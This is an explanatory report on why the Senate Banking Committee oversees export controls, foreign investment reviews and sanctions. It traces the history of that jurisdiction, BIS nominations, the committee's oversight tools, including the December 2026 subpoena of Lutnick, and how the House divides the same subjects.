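# The Senate Banking Committee's authority over export controls, foreign investment reviews and sanctions

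## Why does a banking committee oversee export controls and foreign investment reviews?

The Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs is a standing committee of the United States Senate that works mostly on banks, the Federal Reserve and housing. It also writes the law on exports of goods with military uses, the law on security reviews of foreign investment, and much of the law on financial sanctions. Advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) fall under the export law, so a Senate bill to restrict their sale abroad normally goes to this committee.

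Three executive bodies carry out these laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter whose product, destination or customer falls under the controls must apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of executive departments led by the Treasury, not a congressional committee. It reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and of some land, for security risks. It can negotiate safeguards with the buyer, and the president can block a deal. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, which freeze the property of listed people, companies and governments and forbid Americans to deal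 with them.

### How the Senate assigns subjects

A new Senate bill normally goes first to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the full chamber. If the committee does not act, the bill usually dies. The committee that receives bills on a given subject is called the committee of jurisdiction. The presiding officer assigns bills to committees, in practice on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and senators can appeal. The assignment is normally based on the bill's predominant subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's history *Reorganization of the Senate* (2003). However, under a 1977 resolution summarised in Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 27*, the majority and minority leaders can move to send a bill to two or more committees, either at the same time or one after another.

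Rule XXV of the Senate's standing rules lists the Banking Committee's subjects. In the U.S. Senate's manual, the list includes "Economic stabilization and defense production" and "Export controls", alongside deposit insurance and monetary policy. It does not mention foreign investment, sanctions or BIS.

The full text of Rule XXV, in Budget Counsel's *Rule XXV Standing Committees*, assigns related subjects to other committees. Foreign Relations covers measures "to foster commercial intercourse with foreign nations", Armed Services covers the common defence, and Governmental Affairs covers the management of nuclear export policy. Only the Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls as such. Its Subcommittee on National Security and International Trade and Finance handles them. The Senate Banking Committee's description of that subcommittee still refers to BIS by an older name,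 the Bureau of Export Administration.

### From price controls to export controls

The Senate created its Committee on Banking and Currency on 15 March 1913 to take over banking bills from the Finance Committee. Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act later that year. During the Second World War, the committee's work expanded to include economic controls. The National Archives' *Guide to Senate Records* describes petitions from those years on price and rent controls, gasoline rationing and the Office of Price Administration, the agency that set wartime price ceilings.

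Before the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, no Senate rule spelled out what each committee covered. On 5 June 1946, Senator Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin, who chaired a joint committee on reorganising Congress, told the Senate that committees had picked up subjects partly from their names and partly from the general field in which they worked. A committee could also acquire a subject "if by chance it may have considered original legislation in some new field". La Follette was criticising this arrangement, and his remedy became the 1946 Act, which cut the number of Senate committees by more than half and wrote their subjects into the rules.

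The Banking and Currency Committee's list, as it stood in 1947, covered:

- banking, currency, deposit insurance and the Federal Reserve
- public and private housing
- financial aid to commerce and industry, unless the rules gave it to another committee
- control of the prices of commodities, rents and services

Export controls were not on it. Congress first authorised them in 1940 as a defence measure and kept extending that authority after the war. In February 1949 it replaced that authority with the Export Control Act, and the Senate's bill came out of the Banking and Currency Committee. By the 1951–52 Congress, the committee was taking testimony on export controls in its own investigations.

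The reason the 1949 bill went to the Banking Committee has to be inferred. The National Archives guide lists export controls and defence production among the subjects the committee gained after 1947, but gives neither dates nor reasons. It adds that nobody had published a comprehensive history of the committee.

Export controls probably looked like a branch of price control at the time. The first of the 1949 Act's three purposes was to protect the domestic economy from a drain of scarce materials and from the inflationary effect of foreign demand. When foreign buyers bid for scarce American steel or grain, prices at home rise, and export limits, like price ceilings, address that problem. When Congress last extended the wartime controls before the Act, in December 1947, it did so as part of a law against inflation.

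This can't be the whole explanation, though. The Act's other two purposes were foreign policy and national security, so the bill could as well have gone to Foreign Relations or Armed Services. La Follette's remark helps explain why it didn't. Peacetime export control was new and appeared on no committee's list, so whichever committee handled the first bill had a good claim to the next one. His reform was supposed to stop committees from acquiring subjects this way, but the lists didn't cover a subject their drafters had not foreseen.

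It is easier to explain why the committee oversees the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the original Act contained seven sets of powers, including price and wage ceilings and control of consumer and real estate loans. The Banking and Currency Committee already had jurisdiction over price control and regularly dealt with credit. The Act also set up a Joint Committee on Defense Production to oversee the programme. Its members came from the standing committees of jurisdiction, according to a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025). In 1950 these were the Banking and Currency Committees of the two chambers.

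When Congress first renewed the Act in 1953, it dropped the price, wage and credit controls that best explain the referral, along with the powers to requisition property and settle labour disputes. This left mainly the power to put defence orders ahead of other orders and to pay for new industrial capacity. The committee kept the Act, and later Congresses attached new programmes to it even though its original connection with banking had mostly gone.

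### What the 1977 reorganisation changed

The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave the committee its present name and added urban affairs to its subjects. The larger revision began in October 1976, when Senators Adlai Stevenson III, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Brock, a Tennessee Republican, submitted S. Res. 586, a plan to merge 31 Senate committees into 15. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record (1976), lists "Export controls" as the twelfth of fourteen subjects for the Banking Committee.

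Export controls were not among the subjects the plan would have transferred to Banking from other committees. The Congressional Research Service history lists those transfers, including export promotion from Commerce, foreign trade promotion from Foreign Relations and the whole remit of the Joint Committee on Defense Production. Stevenson and Brock evidently regarded export controls as Banking's already, after more than a quarter of a century of practice, and proposed to write that practice into the rule.

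Stevenson reintroduced the plan in January 1977 as S. Res. 4. The Senate Rules Committee amended it heavily, and the full Senate adopted it on 4 February by 89 votes to 1. The amendments did not change the wording on export controls. The table compares the 1976 proposal with the current Rule XXV, which derives from the 1977 resolution.

| Subject | Proposal of October 1976 | Rule XXV today |
|---|---|---|
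| Export controls | Banking | Banking, same words |
| Economic stabilization and defense production | Banking | Banking, same words |
| Export and foreign trade promotion | Banking | Banking, same words |
| International monetary organisations | Banking | Foreign Relations, but Banking can ask to have such bills referred to it as well |
| Urban mass transit | Excluded from Banking's list | Banking |
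| Renegotiation of government contracts | Not on Banking's list | Banking |

There was bargaining over the committee's jurisdiction in 1977, but the surviving texts show no sign of a dispute over export controls. S. Res. 4 abolished the Senate's part in the Joint Committee on Defense Production but left the question of who would take over its work to later legislation. The general wording of Rule XXV nevertheless gave the Banking Committee jurisdiction over defence production.

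Nothing in the resolution or the history of its passage shows that Stevenson was trying to secure export controls for the committee. He may have wanted to, since he had worked on the subject there and had sponsored the Senate's export control bill in 1974, but a senator who only wanted to describe existing practice would have written the same two words.

### A statute that kept expiring

By the time the Senate wrote export controls into Rule XXV, Congress had replaced the 1949 Act with the Export Administration Act of 1969. The new Act kept the three grounds for control: short supply, foreign policy and national security. Like its predecessor, it had an expiry date, so the committee had to produce a renewal every few years.

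It did not always do so in time. The 1969 Act expired on 30 September 1974 while Stevenson's renewal bill was unfinished. President Ford kept the controls running under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law that gave him emergency powers over foreign commerce, according to his staff's account in the file on the bill, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *10/29/74 S3792 Export Administration Amendments of 1974* (1974).

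The same file illustrates what the committee's work on exports then involved. Much of the bill was about inflation and shortages. It required the Commerce Department to monitor exports that might raise prices at home, and it removed a requirement that foreign demand be "abnormal" before the government could limit exports. It also required the secretary of defense to review certain sales to communist countries and recommend against any that would significantly increase a buyer's military capability, though the president could overrule him.

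That last provision overlapped with what officials called the Jackson Amendment, which had put a similar review into the annual military procurement law a few weeks earlier. Under that amendment, Congress could override a president who allowed an export against the defense secretary's advice. The Defense Department and the White House's economic policy council thought that Stevenson's bill repealed the amendment. The Justice Department declined to take a position. Even in 1974, then, the Banking Committee did not handle all export control legislation, because a provision could become law as part of a defense bill.

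The 1974 renewal ran for two years instead of the three the Ford administration had requested, and the Act lapsed again on 30 September 1976. It was still lapsed when the Senate adopted S. Res. 4. Congress revived it in June 1977 and replaced it with the Export Administration Act of 1979, which gave more weight to national security and technology. The new Act also lapsed repeatedly, and presidents now kept export controls in force during the gaps by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law that is also the legal basis for most US sanctions. Between August 1994 and August 2018, the 1979 Act was in force for only about nine months.

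In September 2001 the Senate passed a new export administration bill from the Banking Committee by 85 votes to 14, but the House never passed a matching one. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) finally gave BIS an authority without an expiry date in 2018.

These long gaps show the limits of the committee's jurisdiction under Rule XXV. The committee could draft the export control statute and hold it back, but the controls continued after the statute expired because officials kept issuing rules and licences under emergency powers. The committee still kept its jurisdiction through the lapses, and senators who wanted a permanent law had to deal with it.

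### The separate route for foreign investment

The committee's authority over CFIUS has a different origin. President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, and for its first thirteen years it mostly monitored foreign investment and had no statutory power to stop a purchase. Worry about Japanese takeovers changed that. In 1986 the electronics company Fujitsu proposed to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chip maker with defence customers. Fujitsu withdrew under political pressure, but the case convinced many in Congress that the president needed a clear power to block such deals.

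Congress gave foreign investment reviews a statutory basis in the trade act of 1988, through a provision known as Exon-Florio after Senator James Exon of Nebraska and Representative James Florio of New Jersey. Exon sat on the Commerce and Armed Services Committees, not on Banking, but the final version of his provision added a new section 721 to the Defense Production Act (DPA). Senate Rule XXV has no entry for foreign investment reviews, but it assigns "defense production" to the Banking Committee. Because Congress placed the provision in the DPA, any amendment to it is an amendment to the DPA and falls under Banking's jurisdiction.

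The drafters had a practical reason to choose the DPA, which already dealt with the president's powers over private industry in the name of national defence. They may also have chosen the statute for the committee that came with it, but the placement alone doesn't prove that.

Nearly all of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, so when the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, the new power over foreign takeovers lapsed too. Congress responded in 1991 by making section 721 permanent. The section is now codified at 50 U.S.C. 4565, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it as one of four provisions exempt from the expiry clause.

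Two later laws strengthened the Banking Committee's claim by amending section 721. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 established CFIUS in statute after a dispute over a Dubai company's purchase of port operations. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018 extended reviews to some minority investments and property deals.

### Outbound investment, military bases and the DPA in 2026

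The most recent additions came in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the committee, presented them as its achievements in the committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025).

One is Scott's Protect Our Bases Act, which followed a Chinese-owned company's attempt in 2022 to buy land near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. CFIUS can only judge the danger of a land purchase if it knows which nearby sites are sensitive, and the Act requires CFIUS member agencies to update their records of such sites and report to Congress every year. These provisions concern the CFIUS process, so they belong in substance with section 721, even if they don't change its text.

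The other is the FIGHT China Act, which Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada led. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States, while this act covers American investment in China. The Treasury can now prohibit certain investments there or require investors to report them. The fields covered include advanced semiconductors, some AI systems, quantum computing and hypersonic materials. Small and low-risk transactions are exempt.

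Cornyn's bill appears to have been drafted as a new title of the DPA. The committee's summary of the final version does not identify the statute it amends, so the link to the DPA should not be given too much weight. The committee could also claim the subject on other grounds, such as the Treasury's role and the bill's concern with investment. Scott's announcement shows that he regarded both measures as his committee's business, even though they became law in a defence bill.

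The DPA is in force as of early December 2026 but is due to expire soon. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress restored it in November with an expiry date of 30 January 2026. The fiscal 2026 NDAA then moved the date to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The next extension came in a stopgap spending bill, whose August 2026 text changes the date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026, section 2004). The president signed the stopgap on 2 September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

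A separate bill that would revise the DPA more fully has been under discussion, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) described it in August. If Congress let the DPA lapse again on 11 December, the government would lose most of its powers to direct defence orders and support production, but CFIUS would keep its authority because section 721 has no expiry date.

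## What power does the committee have over the officials who run export controls?

The Senate must approve the president's nominees for the senior posts at BIS, and the Banking Committee examines them first. The House has no vote on nominations. Once officials take office, the committee can question them, request records and compel testimony. It can't dismiss them or decide licence applications.

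### Which posts come to the committee

The Banking Committee handles nominations for three posts at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The under secretary for industry and security runs the bureau. The assistant secretary for export administration oversees rules and licences and chairs an interdepartmental committee on export policy, according to *Thea Kendler*, the bureau's profile of a former holder of the post. The assistant secretary for export enforcement is in charge of investigating violations.

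These officials work under the secretary of commerce, whose nomination goes instead to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The deputy secretary's nomination does too, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Paul Dabbar, Nominee to Be Deputy Secretary* (2025) shows. Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, therefore never needed the Banking Committee's approval, even though ECRA gives its powers to the secretary and not to BIS.

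Nominees for assistant secretary of commerce can go to different Senate committees. In February 2025 the Senate sent one to the Commerce Committee, according to congress.wiki's *David Rader*, while Landon Heid's nomination as assistant secretary for export administration went to Banking. David Fogel, whose Commerce post involves promoting American exports, also appeared before Banking, according to Manufacturing Dive. That fits the committee's jurisdiction over export promotion.

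The Banking and Finance Committees similarly divide the Treasury's nominations. Banking considers nominees for under secretary for terrorism and financial crimes, whose office includes OFAC. It approved John Hurley for that post by 14 votes to 10 in May 2025, after he proposed a review of existing sanctions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Undersecretary Nominee Advances, Plans Review of Sanctions Listings* (2025). Banking also appears to consider nominees for assistant secretary for investment security, who runs CFIUS from day to day. Finance considers nominees for Treasury secretary and many of the other posts. The Senate Finance Committee's *Results of Executive Session to Consider Favorably Reporting the Following Nominations* (2026) lists nominees for deputy secretary, under secretary and two assistant secretary posts at a single meeting.

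### How a nomination moves through the Senate

A BIS nomination normally goes through six steps:

1. The president sends the nomination to the Senate, which refers it to the Banking Committee.
2. The committee's leaders review the nominee's background, including the results of an FBI investigation.
3. The nominee makes a statement at a public hearing and answers senators' questions.
4. Senators send further questions, and the nominee answers in writing.
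5. The committee votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate.
6. The Senate votes, and a simple majority confirms the nominee.

The background review can interrupt the later steps. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the ranking member (the minority party's leader on the committee), raised questions about the FBI's findings on some nominees for other agencies. The committee then continued its meeting in private, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banking Committee Goes into Closed Session During Markup for Trump Nominees* (2026).

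The written questions often produce the most detailed record of a nominee's views. In *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid* (Heid, 2025), the nominee had to explain when the government should use export controls and what he would weigh in deciding. Nominees have time to draft these answers, so the answers are more careful than remarks at a hearing, but also easier for senators to quote later.

The committee vote gives individual members of the majority some leverage. The committee has 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, so if one Republican joins the Democrats, the vote ties and the nomination does not advance. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, used this leverage to hold up Kevin Warsh's nomination as chair of the Federal Reserve. He relented after the Justice Department ended its investigation of Jerome Powell, then the chair, and the committee approved Warsh by 13 votes to 11, according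 to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh nomination advances after Tillis blockade ends* (2026). A Republican on the committee who cared enough about chip exports could hold up a BIS nominee in the same way.

The full Senate now gives most nominees at this level less individual attention. In September 2025 the Republican majority changed the procedure so that the Senate could confirm many nominees in one vote. The U.S. Senate roll call for 18 September lists dozens of nominees from different departments. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, reported another package of more than 70 nominees, which passed by 51 votes to 47. For an assistant secretary, the committee hearing may be the only time senators question the nominee in public.

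### What recent BIS nominees promised

The Senate quickly confirmed Jeffrey Kessler, the current under secretary. It received his nomination on 3 February 2025, according to congress.wiki, and he testified on 27 February. The confirmation vote on 13 March was 54 to 45, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*. In his prepared statement, Kessler promised to make full use of the tools Congress had given BIS and said that strong enforcement was necessary to deter violations.

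Heid made more specific commitments. He told the committee on 10 April 2025 that he wanted BIS to wage a "continuous battle every single day" to keep restricted technology from China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* (2025). He also suggested a 50% rule for the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, making it harder to get around the list through a subsidiary.

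In his written answers, he said he wanted to stop China from getting advanced American AI technology "either through direct imports or remotely", which would cover Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. He also said he would try to keep advanced chip technology from the Chinese technology company Huawei and update the controls more often. The committee approved him on 6 May by 13 votes to 11, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*.

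Heid never took up the post. President Trump had withdrawn his nomination by mid-September 2025, before the Senate voted on it. Freifeld of Reuters called Heid a China hawk and wrote that the withdrawal raised questions about whether the administration was softening its approach to Beijing. The president's reasons are unclear.

David Peters, the nominee for export enforcement, had a more ordinary confirmation. He promised "vigorous" enforcement, and the committee approved him by 13 votes to 11 on 23 July 2025, over Elizabeth Warren's objection that he was "woefully unprepared", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025). The Senate confirmed him later that year in a single vote on a group of nominees.

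Trump's next choice for export administration, Abby Warren, testified on 23 July 2026. She pledged to keep America's most advanced technologies from helping its adversaries' military ambitions, and to work with allies and Congress (IANS, *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls*, 2026). Scott told her at the hearing that the job would also affect small businesses, the technology sector and American competitiveness (Senate Banking Committee, *Chairman Scott*, 2026).

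It is unclear whether the committee has voted on her nomination since then. On 17 September it approved the nomination of Brian Johnson, who had testified alongside her, to lead the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

These promises about policy are not legally binding. A BIS official serves under the commerce secretary and the president, either of whom may want a different policy. The Senate can't take back its approval after confirming an official, and removing one against the president's wishes requires impeachment by the House and conviction by two-thirds of the senators present. Knowingly lying to a committee is a crime, but an official who made a promise sincerely can later change course without committing one.

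A hearing can do little to settle policy, as the 50% rule that Heid favoured shows. BIS issued a version of it, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025, when Heid was no longer the nominee. In November, after a trade truce between the United States and China, BIS suspended the rule for a year. If Heid had been in office, he would have had to carry out the suspension or resign.

A promise can still be useful to senators, especially if it is specific enough to check. Heid's pledge to update controls frequently would have been fairly easy to check against BIS's output. Kessler's pledge to make full use of his tools is harder to check, because he can argue that restraint is the best use of them.

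Nominees normally also commit to testify when a Senate committee asks. The calendar entry in congress.wiki's *PN25-17*, which tracks Heid's nomination, makes this commitment a condition and extends it to any Senate committee. There is no penalty for breaking the commitment.

### Which oversight powers the minority can use alone

After confirmation, the committee's powers differ in who can use them and in how far they oblige an official to respond.

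| Action | Who can take it | Is the official obliged to respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for information | Any senator | No |
| Request for export control records under ECRA | The chair or the ranking member | Yes, but the provision sets no penalty for refusing |
| Invitation to a hearing | The chair | No |
| Subpoena | The chair, once the committee has authorised it | Yes, but it is hard to enforce against the executive branch |

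The chair's control over hearings matters because both parties can question an official there in public. In July 2022 the committee devoted a hearing entirely to BIS, with Under Secretary Alan Estevez as the only witness, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Export Controls* (2022). The minority can't schedule such a hearing. Senate rules let it call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing the chair has arranged, but those witnesses may decline.

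The ECRA provision, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), is the strongest power that the ranking member can use without the majority. BIS must normally keep licensing information from the public, since applications can reveal a company's customers and technology, but it must give the information to a committee of jurisdiction if the chair or ranking member asks. The committee can publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest, so a ranking member needs support from the majority to release it.

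Elizabeth Warren invoked this provision in a letter to Kessler on 23 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn*, 2026). The letter concerned foundries, which are factories that make chips other companies design. Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume an advanced chip needs an export licence unless they have carried out certain checks.

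According to Elizabeth Warren, the foundry rule worked only in combination with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for certain chips. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and stop enforcing it, but had not issued a replacement more than a year later. Warren argued that foundries might again ship chips to unvetted intermediaries in third countries, because the licence requirement behind the foundry rule had gone. Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was still enforcing the requirement, and Warren asked for the relevant documents and information by 7 August.

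The provision may not cover everything she wanted. It applies to information "obtained" under the export regulations, which clearly includes licence applications and reports from companies, but less clearly includes internal memos on why BIS dropped a rule. It is also unclear whether a court would enforce such a request from a single senator.

Six days later she sent a broader letter to Lutnick and Kessler, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. It did not invoke the ECRA provision, perhaps because many of its questions were about staffing and internal meetings. The letter made several claims about BIS's performance:

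- The average time to process a licence application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025.
- BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 20% fewer than the annual average for 2019 to 2023.
- BIS had added nothing to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023.
- The Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff.

The figures on licences and past Entity List additions come largely from BIS's own annual reports and are fairly solid evidence of a slowdown. The staffing figure is weaker because it covers the whole department. The letter asked how many people had left BIS itself. It also cited press reports that Kessler was causing delays by personally reviewing large numbers of documents, and contrasted this with his confirmation promise. It asked for answers by 12 August.

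The Commerce Department does not appear to have replied publicly to either letter. Senators outside the committee can also write such letters. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, pressed Lutnick over export enforcement in November, according to that committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

### The subpoena vote of December 2026

Whether Lutnick would testify became an issue during the committee's inquiry into how chips made by Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips, had reached China. He had reportedly delayed action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the case. *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he agreed to a public hearing on 10 December but then backed out and offered a private interview. On 1 December Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee,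 said that Lutnick was refusing to testify, according to *Lutnick refusing to testify before Senate banking committee* (Zimmermann, 2026). Scott wrote to Lutnick the same day to tell him to preserve records on Nvidia and Megaspeed.

Lutnick agreed on 2 December to testify in public on 17 December, after repeated negotiations with Scott, threats of a subpoena and White House involvement, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). On 3 December, at a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Tillis proposed authorising a subpoena in case Lutnick changed his mind again. The committee agreed by voice vote, with no audible opposition. Scott can now issue the subpoena without another vote if Lutnick fails to appear.

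The Democrats could not have done this alone, because authorising a subpoena takes a majority of the committee's 24 members. If everyone votes, that means 13 votes, so the Democrats need two Republicans to join them. They need only one to deadlock a nomination. The vote was possible because Republicans, including the chair, were willing to pressure a member of their own party's cabinet.

Enforcing the subpoena would be much harder than authorising it. If Lutnick defied it, the full Senate could vote to refer him for criminal contempt of Congress, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, could decline to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce some subpoenas, but generally not against executive officials who refuse on official grounds with the administration's approval. Lutnick's appearance on 17 December therefore probably depends more on continued support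 from the White House and Senate Republicans than on the threat of a penalty.

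## How does the House divide these subjects, and who shares sanctions?

The House divides export controls and foreign investment reviews between two committees, while the Senate mostly gives them to one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee writes the export control law. The Financial Services Committee, the House's banking committee, writes the DPA, which includes the law on CFIUS. Neither chamber's list of committee subjects mentions sanctions, and several committees in each chamber share responsibility for them.

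### The House rule

House Rule X, the counterpart of Senate Rule XXV, gives the Foreign Affairs Committee jurisdiction over "Export controls, including nonproliferation of nuclear technology and nuclear hardware", "International economic policy" and "Trading with the enemy". This is the 2023–24 wording in *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

The House gives Financial Services jurisdiction over "Economic stabilization, defense production" and price control, and the committee's own list for the current Congress uses the same words. Neither list mentions foreign investment reviews. As in the Senate, the committee that handles the Defense Production Act (DPA) also handles those reviews. A 2026 bill to renew the DPA, H.R. 7688, went to Financial Services alone, according to wtfvote.us' *House Committee on Financial Services*.

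The table gives the committees that usually take the lead.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Arms exports | Foreign Relations | Foreign Affairs |
| DPA and CFIUS | Banking | Financial Services |
| IEEPA, the basis of most sanctions | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Other sanctions laws | Banking or Foreign Relations | Foreign Affairs, often with Financial Services |
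| Tariffs | Finance | Ways and Means |

Since 1975, the Speaker of the House has been able to refer one bill to several committees, so a House bill that combines export controls with restrictions on banks can go to both Foreign Affairs and Financial Services. Since 1995, the Speaker has normally had to name one of the committees as primary.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee also oversees BIS. Kevin Wolf, who once held the export administration post at BIS, was one of the witnesses at the committee's hearing *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*.

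### How export controls moved in 1974

Until the mid-1970s both chambers sent export control bills to their banking committees. On 19 June 1974 the House Committee on Banking and Currency reported H.R. 15264, a bill to renew the export law, in *Amending and extending authority for regulation of exports* (1974). Less than four months later, the House voted to give export controls to another committee.

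That change was part of the Committee Reform Amendments of 1974. Representative Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat, led a select committee that tried to change which subjects most House committees handled. Its draft of December 1973 would have gathered foreign economic policy in the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the House of Representatives* (2003). Foreign Affairs would have taken international trade from Banking and Currency, and tariffs from Ways and Means, the tax-writing committee.

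The draft drew heavy criticism, and members of Ways and Means opposed losing so much of their work. A Democratic Party committee under Julia Butler Hansen of Washington then wrote a milder plan. On 8 October 1974, the House voted 203 to 165 to adopt it instead of Bolling's.

Hansen's plan left most committees' subjects unchanged, and Ways and Means kept tariffs. But it moved export controls and international economic policy to Foreign Affairs, effective 3 January 1975. In return, Foreign Affairs gave the banking committee jurisdiction over international financial and monetary organisations.

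It isn't certain why this part of Bolling's idea survived. The exchange may have made the loss easier for the banking committee to accept. That committee was also busy, and in May 1973 Gerald Ford, then the House minority leader, had suggested to Bolling's committee that some of the banking committee's work go elsewhere.

The Senate made the opposite choice on both subjects in 1977, when it listed export controls in the Banking Committee's jurisdiction and gave international monetary organisations to Foreign Relations. The mismatch between the chambers comes from two reorganisations just over two years apart, and neither chamber has reversed its decision.

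The next major export bill followed the new division. In the spring of 1979, the Senate Banking Committee reported S. 737, sponsored by Adlai Stevenson. The House bill, H.R. 4034, came from a Foreign Affairs subcommittee and was sponsored by Jonathan Bingham, a New York Democrat (Woodard 1979, *The Export Administration Act*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation). A rival House bill, H.R. 3216, went to both Foreign Affairs and Armed Services because it would have given the secretary of defense the main authority over security controls. S. 737 became the Export Administration Act of 1979 that September.

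### The 2018 laws, step by step

ECRA and FIRRMA show how the House divides work on a problem that involves both export controls and foreign investment reviews. By 2017 many in Congress thought Chinese companies were obtaining sensitive American technology in ways existing law did not cover. For example, a Chinese company could buy a minority stake in a start-up or form a joint venture abroad with an American company that supplied the know-how.

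In November 2017 Senator John Cornyn introduced FIRRMA as S. 2098, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. The bill would have let CFIUS review some joint ventures abroad in which an American company shared critical technology. IBM and other large companies objected that CFIUS would be reviewing ordinary foreign business deals, which they said was the job of the export control system.

However, the export control system still had no permanent law. In February 2018 Ed Royce, the California Republican who chaired House Foreign Affairs, introduced H.R. 5040 to provide one. His committee approved it in April, and FreightWaves' *House committee clears export control bill* reported that the bill would end reliance on emergency powers under IEEPA.

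The two banking committees acted on the same day, 22 May 2018. Senate Banking approved S. 2098 by 25 votes to 0, and House Financial Services approved its own version, H.R. 5841, by 53 to 0. From that point the two chambers took different routes:

1. The Senate put the Banking Committee's FIRRMA text into its annual defence bill, which it passed on 18 June by 85 votes to 10.
2. The House passed H.R. 5841 separately on 26 June by 400 votes to 2. That version appears to have included Royce's export control text as well.
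3. Negotiators from the two chambers put both laws into the final defence bill, H.R. 5515.
4. The House approved the result on 26 July by 359 votes to 54, and the Senate on 1 August by 87 to 10. President Trump signed it on 13 August.

Congress's main change was to drop Cornyn's proposed CFIUS reviews of joint ventures. Instead, ECRA required the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. A joint venture abroad would then need a licence if it involved exporting a controlled technology, whatever form the deal took.

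This solution tied the two laws together. Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who then chaired Senate Banking, explained the link at a July 2019 hearing (Senate Banking Committee, *Export Control Reform Implementation*, 2020). When BIS designates an emerging technology under ECRA, the technology also becomes a "critical technology" under FIRRMA, and many foreign investments in companies that make it become subject to CFIUS notification rules. A Commerce Department bureau can therefore widen the reach of a committee led by Treasury.

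Congress also weakened the bill's provisions on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. In April 2018 BIS had cut ZTE off from American technology for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and Trump then moved to lift the ban. The Senate Banking Committee voted 23 to 2 to make that harder, and the full Senate's defence bill would have restored the penalties. The final law did neither and instead restricted federal agencies' use of ZTE and Huawei equipment.

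The Senate Banking Committee does not appear to have reported its own export control bill in 2018. ECRA came largely from House Foreign Affairs, even though Banking had sole jurisdiction in the Senate and now oversees how BIS carries out the law. A committee of jurisdiction can still shape a law by negotiating over the other chamber's text.

### Why sanctions have several homes

American sanctions law has roots in banking law. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president power over foreign exchange, gold exports and transfers of credit. President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks, and Congress then approved this by extending the power to peacetime emergencies. Later presidents used the same section, 5(b), to impose trade embargoes, control investment abroad and keep export controls in force after their own statute had lapsed. By 1977 the section had become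 "essentially an unlimited grant of authority", according to the House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977).

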